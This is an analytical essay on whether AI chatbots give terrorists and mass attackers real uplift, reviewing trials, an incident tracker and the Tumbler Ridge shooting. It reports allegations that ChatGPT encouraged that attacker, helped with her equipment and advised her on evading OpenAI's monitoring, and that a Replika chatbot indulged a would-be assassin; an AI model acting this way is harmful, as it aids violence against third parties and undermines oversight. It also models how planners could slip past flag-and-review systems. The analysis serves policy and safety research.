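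On either dating, most of the use involved models that are now well behind the best available. Today's models are probably better critics than the ones Boko Haram used, so a similar group may gain more now than the study found. Developers have also strengthened some safeguards since then, so today's closed models may help less readily than the study suggests. Neither change makes much difference to a group that runs an open-weight model without safety training.

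Juelich argues that governments should stop treating terrorist use of AI as a hypothetical future risk. Her findings about use support this and are strong evidence against the idea that organised groups had barely moved beyond propaganda. They don't refute Hall's prediction that the gains would be incremental, because a group can use AI extensively and gain only a little from it. Former members said the group's use of AI remained conventional, though some were open to mass-casualty weapons. A better test of Hall's prediction would compare attacks by units with and without AI, while allowing for changes in weapons and in the army they were fighting.

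### What the incident tracker counts

Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation behind the benchmark of 27 models, also keeps a tracker of real incidents. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, reports that the tracker contains more than 30 public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths.

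A death is linked to AI if it happened in one of these cases, whether or not the chatbot made any difference. To say that AI caused deaths, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise:

deaths caused by AI = deaths with AI − deaths without AI

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a train timetable and later kills five people. All five deaths are linked to AI, but AI caused none of them if he could have found the timetable on the railway's website. If a chatbot's criticism of his plan raised the number of deaths from four to five, AI caused one of the five linked deaths. If its encouragement persuaded him to attack when he would otherwise have stayed at home, AI caused all five. The number of deaths AI caused can also be negative, because bad advice can make a plan less dangerous.

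The tracker's total is therefore an upper limit on the deaths that AI caused in the recorded cases, and the true figure for those cases could be far lower. The total may miss other deaths that AI has caused, because a case becomes public only if investigators find the chats and somebody mentions them. Boko Haram's units were operating for years before Juelich's study described them publicly. A lone attacker's use of a chatbot may stay hidden until a trial, or permanently if nobody can unlock the phone.

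*Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) counts 5,582 deaths and 2,944 attacks worldwide in 2025, and Europol reports 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences in the European Union that year. The tracker's total of more than 30 cases is small by comparison, but dividing it by either figure would be misleading because the tracker also includes mass violence with no political aim. One example is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, which has drawn attention mainly for what the company behind the chatbot knew beforehand.

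Recorded cases do seem to be increasing. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) takes its title from this trend. But more people in general now use chatbots, and police have learned to look for chat histories, so the count would rise even if chatbots gave attackers no useful help. Eventually, using a chatbot may be as unremarkable for an attacker as using a search engine. We would then learn very little from a count of cases that doesn't distinguish between kinds of help.

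### Individual attackers

The case Hall knew about was Jaswant Singh Chail's. Chail tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II in 2021, when he was 19. Beforehand, he spent several weeks talking to a chatbot on Replika, an app that offers artificial companions. Hall describes the chatbot as a virtual girlfriend. Chail saw himself as an assassin from *Star Wars* and said he was avenging a 1919 massacre in Amritsar. Allen calls the chatbot "overly pliant" and says it allegedly indulged his fantasy.

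That makes it a case of encouragement. Even if Chail and the chatbot discussed his plan, the chatbot agreed with it rather than criticising it. It could still have contributed to the attack by making Chail more likely to go ahead. In December 2025 Allen considered Chail's the only confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped to radicalise someone towards political violence, though a case then before the French courts suggested that it had happened there too.

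Las Vegas police said in January 2025 that the man who blew up a Cybertruck there had used ChatGPT to look up facts while preparing. A federal court filing on the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, similarly described the bomber's use of an AI chat application as research. Neither account describes the chatbot finding faults in a plan and the attacker returning with a new version.

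Allen's list also includes the stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025, a foiled plot in Singapore, and an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers. He says attackers in this group of cases used AI for help with weapons and "other facets of operational planning", but he does not say what each person asked. "Planning" could cover any of the five kinds of help, so these cases show that attackers used chatbots but not whether any of them used a critique loop.

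Short public descriptions could easily omit a chatbot's repeated feedback on a plan. A police spokesman who says that a suspect "used ChatGPT to plan the attack" might be summarising one factual question or weeks of criticism and revision. To tell which, an investigator would need the conversations, in order, and the drafts of the plan. The investigator could then check whether the chatbot pointed out a fault, whether the attacker changed that part, and whether the attacker asked again.

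Europol found that most attacks and plots in the European Union in 2025 involved lone actors or small groups. Individuals are much less able than groups to review an attack afterwards, which is the best-documented form of feedback loop in the Boko Haram study. Someone who dies or goes to prison after a first attack has no next operation to improve. Any feedback from a chatbot would have to come almost entirely before the attack, when the planner has no results to show which criticisms were right.

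## Whether a better plan leads to more deaths

A better attack plan probably increases deaths on average, but by much less than the improvement on paper would suggest. The nearest evidence comes from records of real plots and from trials in which beginners did harmless laboratory work with or without a language model. The records show that people outside the plot stop many attacks. In the trials, models helped beginners far more with problems on a computer than with hands-on laboratory work.

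### How far planning limits harm

An attacker needs skill, materials, an opportunity and the resolve to go through with the attack, and must avoid discovery until it happens. Criticism of a written plan can show that one of these is missing, but it can't supply most of them.

Counts of plots give a rough idea of how much difference better planning could make. Europol's totals for 2024 and 2025 add up to 103 attacks in the European Union, including attempts. Of these, 56 were completed, 39 were foiled and eight failed. If perfect planning had turned all eight failures into completed attacks and changed nothing else, the number completed would have risen by 14%, to 64. Discovery by others stopped almost five times as many attacks as failure did. In START's American figures, too, outsiders at least partly foiled most plots.

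The 14% is not an upper limit on extra deaths, because a better plan might also make an attack that goes ahead more deadly. The nine completed jihadist attacks in the EU in 2025 killed five people, so at least four of them killed nobody. Poor planning may also be why the police noticed some of the foiled plots. On the other hand, START counts a change of heart as a failure, and advice about a plan may not prevent one.

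A direct comparison of plots that killed people with plots that didn't would be better evidence. *American jihadi terrorism* (Chermak et al., 2016) noted that few studies had made this comparison quantitatively for jihadist plots against the United States. Such a comparison would still have trouble isolating the effect of the plan, because people who plan carefully may also be more skilled and more determined. Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who knows that an attack killed many people will be inclined to think it was well planned. A fair test of premise 4 would need experts to rate old plans without knowing the outcomes, and then a check of whether the higher-rated plans had killed more people.

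Without such a study, most of what is known about the other limits is expert judgement. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 policy brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that untrained people often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and that AI cannot remove those causes. It adds that advanced operations also need money, trust between members and practical experience. The brief gives no figures for how often each of these factors decides the outcome. It reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the past decade, which suggests that most attackers rely on familiar methods and that a critic may have little to add to their plans.

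Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, says in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that the success of an attack has many dimensions and is unlikely to depend purely on AI. He expects more attacks that involve AI in some way, which doesn't mean that AI will cause more attacks.

### Five stages in a row

Some arithmetic shows why a large improvement in one part of a plan can make a small difference to the result. Suppose the charity run needs five things to go right: the council gives permission, the volunteers turn up, the supplies arrive, the weather holds and enough runners enter. Each has a 50% chance, and none affects the others:

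chance that all five go right = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

A chatbot then helps the organiser fix the supplies, which raises that stage to 90%:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

The run is now 80% more likely to succeed, but its chance of success is still only about 6%. If the council is certain to refuse permission, the run can't succeed, however good the rest of the plan is.

The same help raises the chance of success more for someone who has nearly everything else in place. If the other four stages each have a 90% chance of success, raising the last one from 50% to 90% takes the overall chance from 33% to 59%. The relative gain is again 80%, but it adds 26 percentage points instead of less than three. An armed group with weapons, money and experienced members, such as Boko Haram, may therefore gain more from a good critic than a beginner does, even though the beginner's plan has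 more faults.

All these calculations assume that the stages are independent, which they seldom are in real projects. The same person usually handles several stages, so someone who is good at one tends to be good at the others. Suppose half of all organisers have a 90% chance at every stage and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each stage is still 50%, but about 30% of the runs succeed instead of 3%, and nearly all the successes come from the able half. Raising one stage to 90% for everybody now changes almost nothing, because the able organisers already had a 90% chance at that stage and the others still have four stages at 10%.

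Dependence can also make critique more valuable. One good piece of advice may help at several stages at once, and raising the chance of success at each of the five stages from 50% to 60% raises the overall chance from 3% to about 8%. A second try helps too, since a stage with a 50% chance of success has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts. But improving one stage can hurt another. An organiser who spends an extra month perfecting the route may lose volunteers, and an attacker who spends longer preparing gives other people more time to notice.

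### Know-how that instructions leave out

Some stages are hard to improve through advice because they depend on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that instructions don't convey. A baker told to "knead until smooth" learns what smooth feels like by handling dough. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* describes people picking up such details by watching someone else and then teaching the next person. AI changes a lot when the hard part of a project is finding information, but less when it is physical work that depends on feel and judgement.

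In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet weapons plant in Kazakhstan that took five years to produce a weapon, even though it had detailed written procedures from the institute that designed it. Scientists from the institute had to come and work beside the plant's staff, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments. She argues that some of the knowledge needed is held by teams, so no individual has all of it and it is lost when the team splits up. She also thinks many assessments go wrong because they judge only the first stage of a weapon's development, though every later stage needs its own skills.

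Her point about beginners applies to critique loops. Someone without basic knowledge of a subject cannot tell when an AI's advice is wrong, and may be unable to describe what has gone wrong. For example, a novice baker who doesn't notice that the dough is too wet won't mention it to the AI.

Other researchers think tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than this suggests. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They warn against treating inexperience as protection. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) also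 argue that relying on tacit knowledge creates a false sense of security, because much of what makes a technical project succeed can be put into words. As part of their evidence, they cite guidance from 2024 models that they judged accurate. This does not settle the disagreement, since Ouagrham-Gormley claims that even accurate guidance is not enough.

The argument is almost entirely about biology, where the procedures are long and delicate. It barely covers attacks that need no laboratory, though these also depend on things a written plan can't supply, such as composure under stress.

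### Trials of doing as well as planning

If tacit knowledge is a real barrier, models should help people more with answering questions than with carrying out procedures. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much models help with answering questions. They gave complex biology problems to 57 people with little or no relevant experience, who worked on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Participants did some of the work with several leading models and some with the internet alone. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and 17% is about 3.4 times 5%.

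Novices with models beat experts with only the internet on three of the four problem sets that both groups tried. Models alone often did even better. The novices were poor judges of their own answers, and those who used models and said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time.

Criticism may have been part of the benefit. Corrections of major errors were 37 percentage points more common in responses written with a model, while independent explanation and research did not change significantly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that error correction may explain more of the improvement than explanation or information gathering. But a language model did the classifying, the estimate is imprecise (the plausible range is 6 to 67 points), and only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help.

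*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early pilot study of practical work at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure using safe materials, in which each day's work depended on the day before. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

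After a second attempt, four of the five people with ChatGPT and three of the five without it had finished. (The paper also says only one more person in the internet group finished on the second attempt, which would make that group's total two.) Staff gave hints to people who were stuck, so neither group's results show what a beginner can do alone. In earlier sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could process video repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Anyone at the machine would notice this mistake, which rereading the plan would not reveal.

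*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran for the research organisation Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks that served as a safe stand-in for more dangerous work. They had 39 four-hour sessions, unlimited attempts and no technical help from staff. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the leading language models of the time, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. The judges didn't know who had used a model.

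Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues also combined results from all five tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the data. Their best estimate was that people with models had 1.4 times the internet group's success rate on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

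The models seemed to help people get further before they failed. Four of the tasks had 22 steps in total, and for 21 of those steps, more of the model group than of the internet group got that far. The exception was the final step of one task. The stage arithmetic would lead one to expect this when people get help at some stages but have a low chance of success at others.

Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text only describes. Two in five participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work, so the models received only what those users described in words.

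The result surprised specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), who had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, reports in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that the outcome led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. He adds that such trials measure a model's ability combined with its users' skill in using it, so they may underestimate what a more practised user could do.

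Zhang's study and the Active Site trial used many of the same models, including Claude Opus 4, and both compared novices who had the models with novices who had only the internet. Those with the models did more than three times as well on computer problems in Zhang's study, but were no better at finishing the core laboratory tasks in the Active Site trial. Opus 4 also more than doubled scores in Anthropic's planning trial. The comparison between these studies is imprecise because the people, tasks and marking all differed, but it is the best available sign that gains on written and computer tasks shrink when people have to do the physical work.

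### Where the beginners got stuck

The shrinkage could have happened because beginners lacked hands-on skill, in which case better models may not help them much, or because the models gave them bad advice, in which case newer models should help more. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the chat transcripts and notebooks to find out which. In one of the core tasks, participants had to make two choices on paper before starting the practical work. The table follows the 77 participants who had models.

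| Point reached | People | Share of those at the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| Began the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

Many of the 56 people whom the original analysis counted as requesting the right materials had also requested wrong ones, which they then used. Counting them this way made the practical work look like the main obstacle. Of the 29 who started the practical work with a plan that could succeed, 41% completed it.

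If all 60 people who requested materials had made both choices correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose badly may also have been worse at the practical work. Still, it suggests that planning errors kept many people from completing the task, and a competent critic could catch these errors. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift.

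Automation may also reduce the practical skill users need. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare and restock the materials, and deal with some breakdowns. Nobody has shown that a beginner could do dangerous work with it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the evidence on laboratory uplift as mixed and suggests that experts in related fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

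None of these trials reproduces an attacker's circumstances. Success was easier for the Active Site participants because they had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain anything in secret and completed the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. But a determined attacker might work for longer than eight weeks and would have newer models.

### Efficiency, slow change or a coach

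Terrorism researchers disagree about how much these modest gains matter. Andrew Glazzard, a professor of national security at Coventry University, and two colleagues argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They consider what the technology lets a terrorist do in practice, how easily he can use it, and what effect it has. They conclude that chatbots speed up planning research that was already possible online, but that invented facts may cause problems for the user. They also find that terrorists adopt new means of communication early but tend to choose attack methods that are cheap, familiar and reliable. The researchers are also cautious because of past warnings. President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks in 2009, yet there is still no destructive cyberattack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation.

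The lack of evidence for large gains gives their case only limited support, because hardly anyone has studied the question. They point out that a systematic review of AI and terrorism found 28 relevant studies, and only one discussed how terrorists benefit from easier access to information, and only in passing. They also could not consider Juelich's study of Boko Haram, which came out later.

In a CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian take a similar view to Glazzard's but give small gains more weight. They expect the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with a modest rise in the competence of less skilled attackers. They mention that AI can help users iterate by suggesting ideas and advising on problems, which is close to a critique loop. They say small improvements could matter where lone attackers are already a serious threat or where a capable group carries out many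 attacks. Their view is not fully independent of Glazzard's, since they quote his article on the habit of reasoning from worst cases.

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism says he agrees with nearly all of Glazzard's reasoning but draws a different conclusion. He argues that if terrorists like tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, a capable open-weight model without its safety training is just what they would want. He told DW that having a coach is different from finding a manual. He thinks the usual objection, that the information is online anyway, wrongly assumes that a single answer would make an incapable person capable, when the help comes in small pieces that add up over a long exchange.

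How much small gains add up to depends on whether they shrink, as the fault equation predicts. If each of 20 exchanges raises the chance of success by 3% of its current value, the chance ends up about 80% higher. If the first gain is 3% and each later one is four-fifths as large as the one before, the chance ends up about 16% higher.

The trials give Hadley's argument some support, but only on written problems. In Zhang's study, scores rose over time on most sets of problems when people could use models and barely changed when they couldn't. In the one Active Site trial task where researchers checked, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed. That is weak evidence against his argument, because people may use a chatbot more when they are struggling.

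Encouragement works differently because it acts on resolve in the stage arithmetic. Someone who would give up without it has an overall chance of zero. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, told DW that AI can validate someone's grievances before they begin any research or planning. She also said there was not necessarily evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists.

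If Glazzard is right, attackers who use AI should prepare faster or more cheaply than similar attackers who don't, while killing about as many people. Attacks that nobody with the same skill and resources had managed before would be evidence against his view. If CSIS is right, inexperienced attackers will become more competent over several years while sophisticated attacks stay rare. Deaths vary so much from year to year that such a trend would be hard to see early.

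If Hadley is right, long conversations should have an effect that a document containing the same facts does not. Researchers could test this safely by giving some first-time organisers of charity events a chatbot and others a written guide with the same advice, then counting the events that take place and rating how well they go. If the chatbot group held more events but its plans were about as good as the other group's, encouragement would be the likelier cause. If its plans kept improving and its events also went better, that would support Hadley's claim that small corrections add up.

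## What chat records reveal and when companies tell the police

Premise 5 is that a higher risk of getting caught does not cancel what an attacker gains from a better plan. A person who takes a plan to a closed chatbot 20 times leaves 20 conversations on a company's servers, where software can scan them and staff can read them. Each conversation gives the company another chance to notice, but this protects people only if the company then does something that stops the attack. In the best-documented case so far, the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, OpenAI noticed the shooter's account eight months beforehand and closed it, but did not tell the police.

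### Telling someone first

People who study targeted violence have known for decades that attackers often reveal their intentions. They call this "leakage", and looking for it is a large part of threat assessment, which means judging whether a particular person is likely to attack. In 2002 the US Secret Service and the Department of Education published the Safe School Initiative, a study of 37 school attacks. In 30 of them, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning an attack. That person was usually a friend, schoolmate or sibling, and the information rarely reached an adult. A 2018 FBI study of 63 active shooters of all ages found leakage in 56% of cases.

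These studies start with attackers and look back, so they can't show how many people say similar things but never hurt anyone, though such people presumably far outnumber the attackers.

Chatbots could add to leakage or replace some of it. A teenager who would once have boasted to a friend, who might have told a teacher, may confide in a chatbot instead. But a chat log is more complete than a friend's memory, and anyone who wants detailed criticism of a plan has to describe it.

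### The account that OpenAI closed

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) puts the number of wounded at 27.

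O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed the main facts about her first account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news site, the Wall Street Journal found that employees had discussed whether to alert the Canadian police.

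The attacker also had a second account, created on the same device as the first, according to court documents described in NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police.

In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a letter in a local newspaper saying he was "deeply sorry that we ..." about the account, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports. O'Leary had already told the minister that OpenAI would refer the same account under its newer criteria. In these statements, neither Altman nor O'Leary conceded that the law required a report in June 2025 or that a report would have prevented the attack.

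The second point may never be settled. Local police had already visited the attacker's home several times over concerns about her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. The plaintiffs argue that a referral from OpenAI might have persuaded officers to intervene. That is plausible, since a new warning means more to someone who has already seen several. But the referral would have come eight months before the attack, and nobody knows what the police would have done or how long any effect would have lasted.

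The attacker may also have confided in another person. US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that she exchanged messages with the attacker for months, gave advice and agreed not to call the police. If the charge is true, this was also leakage of the traditional kind, and nobody reported either the messages or the chat logs to the police before the attack.

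### What the lawsuits allege

Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April and another 30 in September, accusing the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, attributed the September suits to OpenAI's leaving mediation, which he called "inexcusable", according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province also sued later that month, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counts more than 50 suits in all that blame ChatGPT for harm to users or people around them.

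The two sides disagree about who made the decision in June 2025 and why. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's threat specialists recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, and that the company's leaders, to protect its reputation and valuation, twice rejected the recommendation. OpenAI denies that motive and says Altman was not involved. The suits also blame another senior executive, a claim that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, calls "absolutely false" in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026).

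OpenAI asked the court to keep the attacker's conversations sealed, but Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused on 3 December. She allowed narrow redactions for specific guidance on weapons and for references to third parties. Five days later the plaintiffs filed complaints that quote the conversations.

According to those complaints, ChatGPT discussed mass violence with the attacker for more than a year. It allegedly wrote violent stories for her, encouraged her, helped her with a technical problem in her equipment and advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. The plaintiffs count more than 100 questions about weapons and explosives between June 2025 and the attack, and say ChatGPT treated them as routine. They also say that on the day of the attack it answered a question about timing.

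OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. In its motion to dismiss the suits, it says ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) also reports OpenAI's statement that more than 10,000 messages mentioned neither the school nor any of the plaintiffs. The complete logs are not public, so outsiders can't check how representative the quotations are. Both accounts could be accurate, because ChatGPT could have refused more than 1,800 requests and still given dangerous answers to others.

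Most of the alleged help consisted of looking up facts, drafting text or offering encouragement. The help with equipment comes closest to criticism. Press accounts of the complaints do not describe the attacker presenting a plan, hearing what was wrong with it, changing it and asking again, so the case is weak evidence that repeated criticism makes attacks worse. It is much better evidence on premise 5, because the attacker consulted a monitored chatbot for months and OpenAI's systems flagged her, yet the police heard nothing until after the attack.

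OpenAI cites the 1,800 refusals in its defence, but they could also have served as a warning. Very few ordinary users can have had so many requests refused, so a simple count of refusals per user might have put her near the top of a list for review. How useful that would have been depends on how many of the refusals came after the ban, when OpenAI did not know that the second account was hers.

OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to report her. It says it lacks the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. In California that duty goes back to *Tarasoff*, a 1976 state supreme court decision. OpenAI also cites the First Amendment right of ChatGPT's users to receive information. *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026) reports that the company had argued in September that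 the cases belong in British Columbia. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a similar defence in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says in that case that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The hearing on OpenAI's motion is scheduled for 11 February 2027. If OpenAI wins on the question of duty, companies will still largely decide for themselves whether to tell the police, unless lawmakers change that.

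### From an automated flag to a police referral

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), the company uses software to scan what users write and how they behave. Some tools classify text, others analyze whole conversations, and others compare material with lists of known content. When the software flags an account or conversation, a trained reviewer assesses it in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A ban may extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

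A small share of cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against set criteria with help from mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. The basic arrangement predates the shooting. In a 2025 statement reported in heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, OpenAI said that a small team reviewed such conversations and might refer them to the police.

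A threshold based on imminence works for emergencies, such as a user who says he is on his way to someone's house with a gun, but it works poorly for slow planning. Someone who goes through many rounds of criticism and revision probably has weeks or months to spare, so the attack is least likely to look imminent in the early rounds, when there is most time to intervene. The June 2025 decision fits this pattern, since the attack was eight months away.

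OpenAI says it has since made the criteria more flexible. It still looks for imminent and credible risk, but a user no longer needs to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on its automated systems' thresholds.

Improved criteria help with old cases only if the company reviews those cases again. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts several months before her letter, which may mean before the attack. If so, rechecking accounts it had already banned might have identified the attacker's account in time. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked OpenAI to review the past year's flagged messages again. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that Altman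 told him such reassessments were under way. Solomon also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new protocols.

### Twenty chances to notice

An invented example shows how much depends on the decision after a flag. Suppose a planner has 20 sessions with a chatbot, each with a 5% chance of being flagged. The company acts on some share of flags, and "acts" here means that it does something that ends the plot:

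chance of no intervention = (1 − chance of a flag × share acted on)²⁰

If the company acts on 20% of flags, the planner faces a 1% risk of action in each session and has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of getting through all 20 sessions without any. If it acts on 80%, the risk per session is 4% and the chance of getting through all 20 falls to 44%. In both cases, the software flags 64% of such planners at least once.

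The formula assumes that each decision is independent. In practice, the same reviewers apply the same threshold each time, so a planner whose messages fall just short of it once may fall short every time. In the extreme case, the company would act on any flag for 20% of planners and never act on the rest. The chance of no intervention would then be 87% rather than 82%. An organised group like Boko Haram could also split the sessions between accounts, which would make a pattern harder to see.

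The table compares the gain from repeated help with the risk of being discovered during 20 sessions. It uses the earlier example, in which 20 exchanges raised a plan's chance of success by about 80% if every gain was 3%, and by about 16% if the gains shrank. It shows how many attacks would succeed among planners who would have had 100 successes without a chatbot.

| Company's response | Gains stay at 3% | Gains shrink each time |
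|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 181 | 116 |
| Acts on 20% of flags | 148 | 95 |
| Acts on 80% of flags | 80 | 51 |

Premise 5 holds only in the cells above 100. If the gains shrink with each session, a company can cancel them even if it ignores most flags, but if they don't shrink, it has to act on most flags to do so. Nobody outside the companies knows the real rates. Planners who stop after three or four sessions would run much less risk than those who go on to 20, and would still keep a good part of any shrinking gain.

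A ban counts as an intervention only if it stops the plot. By this definition, OpenAI's ban in June 2025 was not an intervention, because the attacker continued with another account. A ban could also make matters worse by showing a planner that the company is watching.

### False alarms and the privacy objection

A company that wants to act on more flags has to deal with the people who are flagged by mistake. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack, and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

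innocent people flagged = 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Even if the software also catches all 100 planners, only about one flagged person in 10,000 is planning an attack. If human reviewers then clear 99% of the innocent people, they would still refer 10,000 of them to the police, along with at most 100 planners. For half of all referrals to be right, the software and reviewers together could wrongly refer only one innocent user in ten million.

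Acting on more flags makes people safer only if the reviewers are good at choosing which ones to act on. In the earlier example, if reviewers can't tell planners from anyone else, acting on 80% of flags instead of 20% means reporting 800,000 innocent people rather than 200,000. The police could not follow up so many reports, and the few that mattered would be hard to find.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues on privacy grounds against lowering the threshold for reporting users to the police. He distinguishes between regulating what a chatbot tells people and requiring a company to monitor what people tell it. He warns that low standards could expose users to police investigations "or worse". The same logic would apply to emails, text messages and stored documents, and so to nearly everything people write. He agrees that in hindsight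 a report would have been better than a ban, but thinks OpenAI should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it.

Much of the argument for caution about police referrals is convincing. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and a person with frightening thoughts may stop asking for help if they expect a visit from the police. Violent messages may also come from novelists writing about murder or teenagers who don't mean what they say. A mistaken referral can do serious harm, particularly if armed officers arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis.

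The objection is weaker against a narrow rule. By the time OpenAI's staff considered a referral in June 2025, software had scanned the conversations, people had read them, and the company had judged them bad enough for a ban, so most of the intrusion had already happened. Referring more of the accounts that reviewers have closed for planning violence would affect far fewer people than scanning more widely or reporting every flag. The size of the difference is unknown, which supports Geist's main demand that companies disclose their standards for escalating a case and publish yearly totals of their reports to the police. If they also published the outcomes of those reports, researchers could begin to replace the invented numbers above with real ones.

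### What Canadian and US lawmakers have done

Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, or Bill C-34, on 10 June 2026. It would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and require it to issue guidelines on when an online service should notify the RCMP. In the text published by Parliament, the guidelines cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone causing death or serious injury. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's and does not mention imminence. However, the guidelines would be weaker than a legal duty to report because they would only set out what a company should do. Under the bill, companies also need not search proactively for harmful content.

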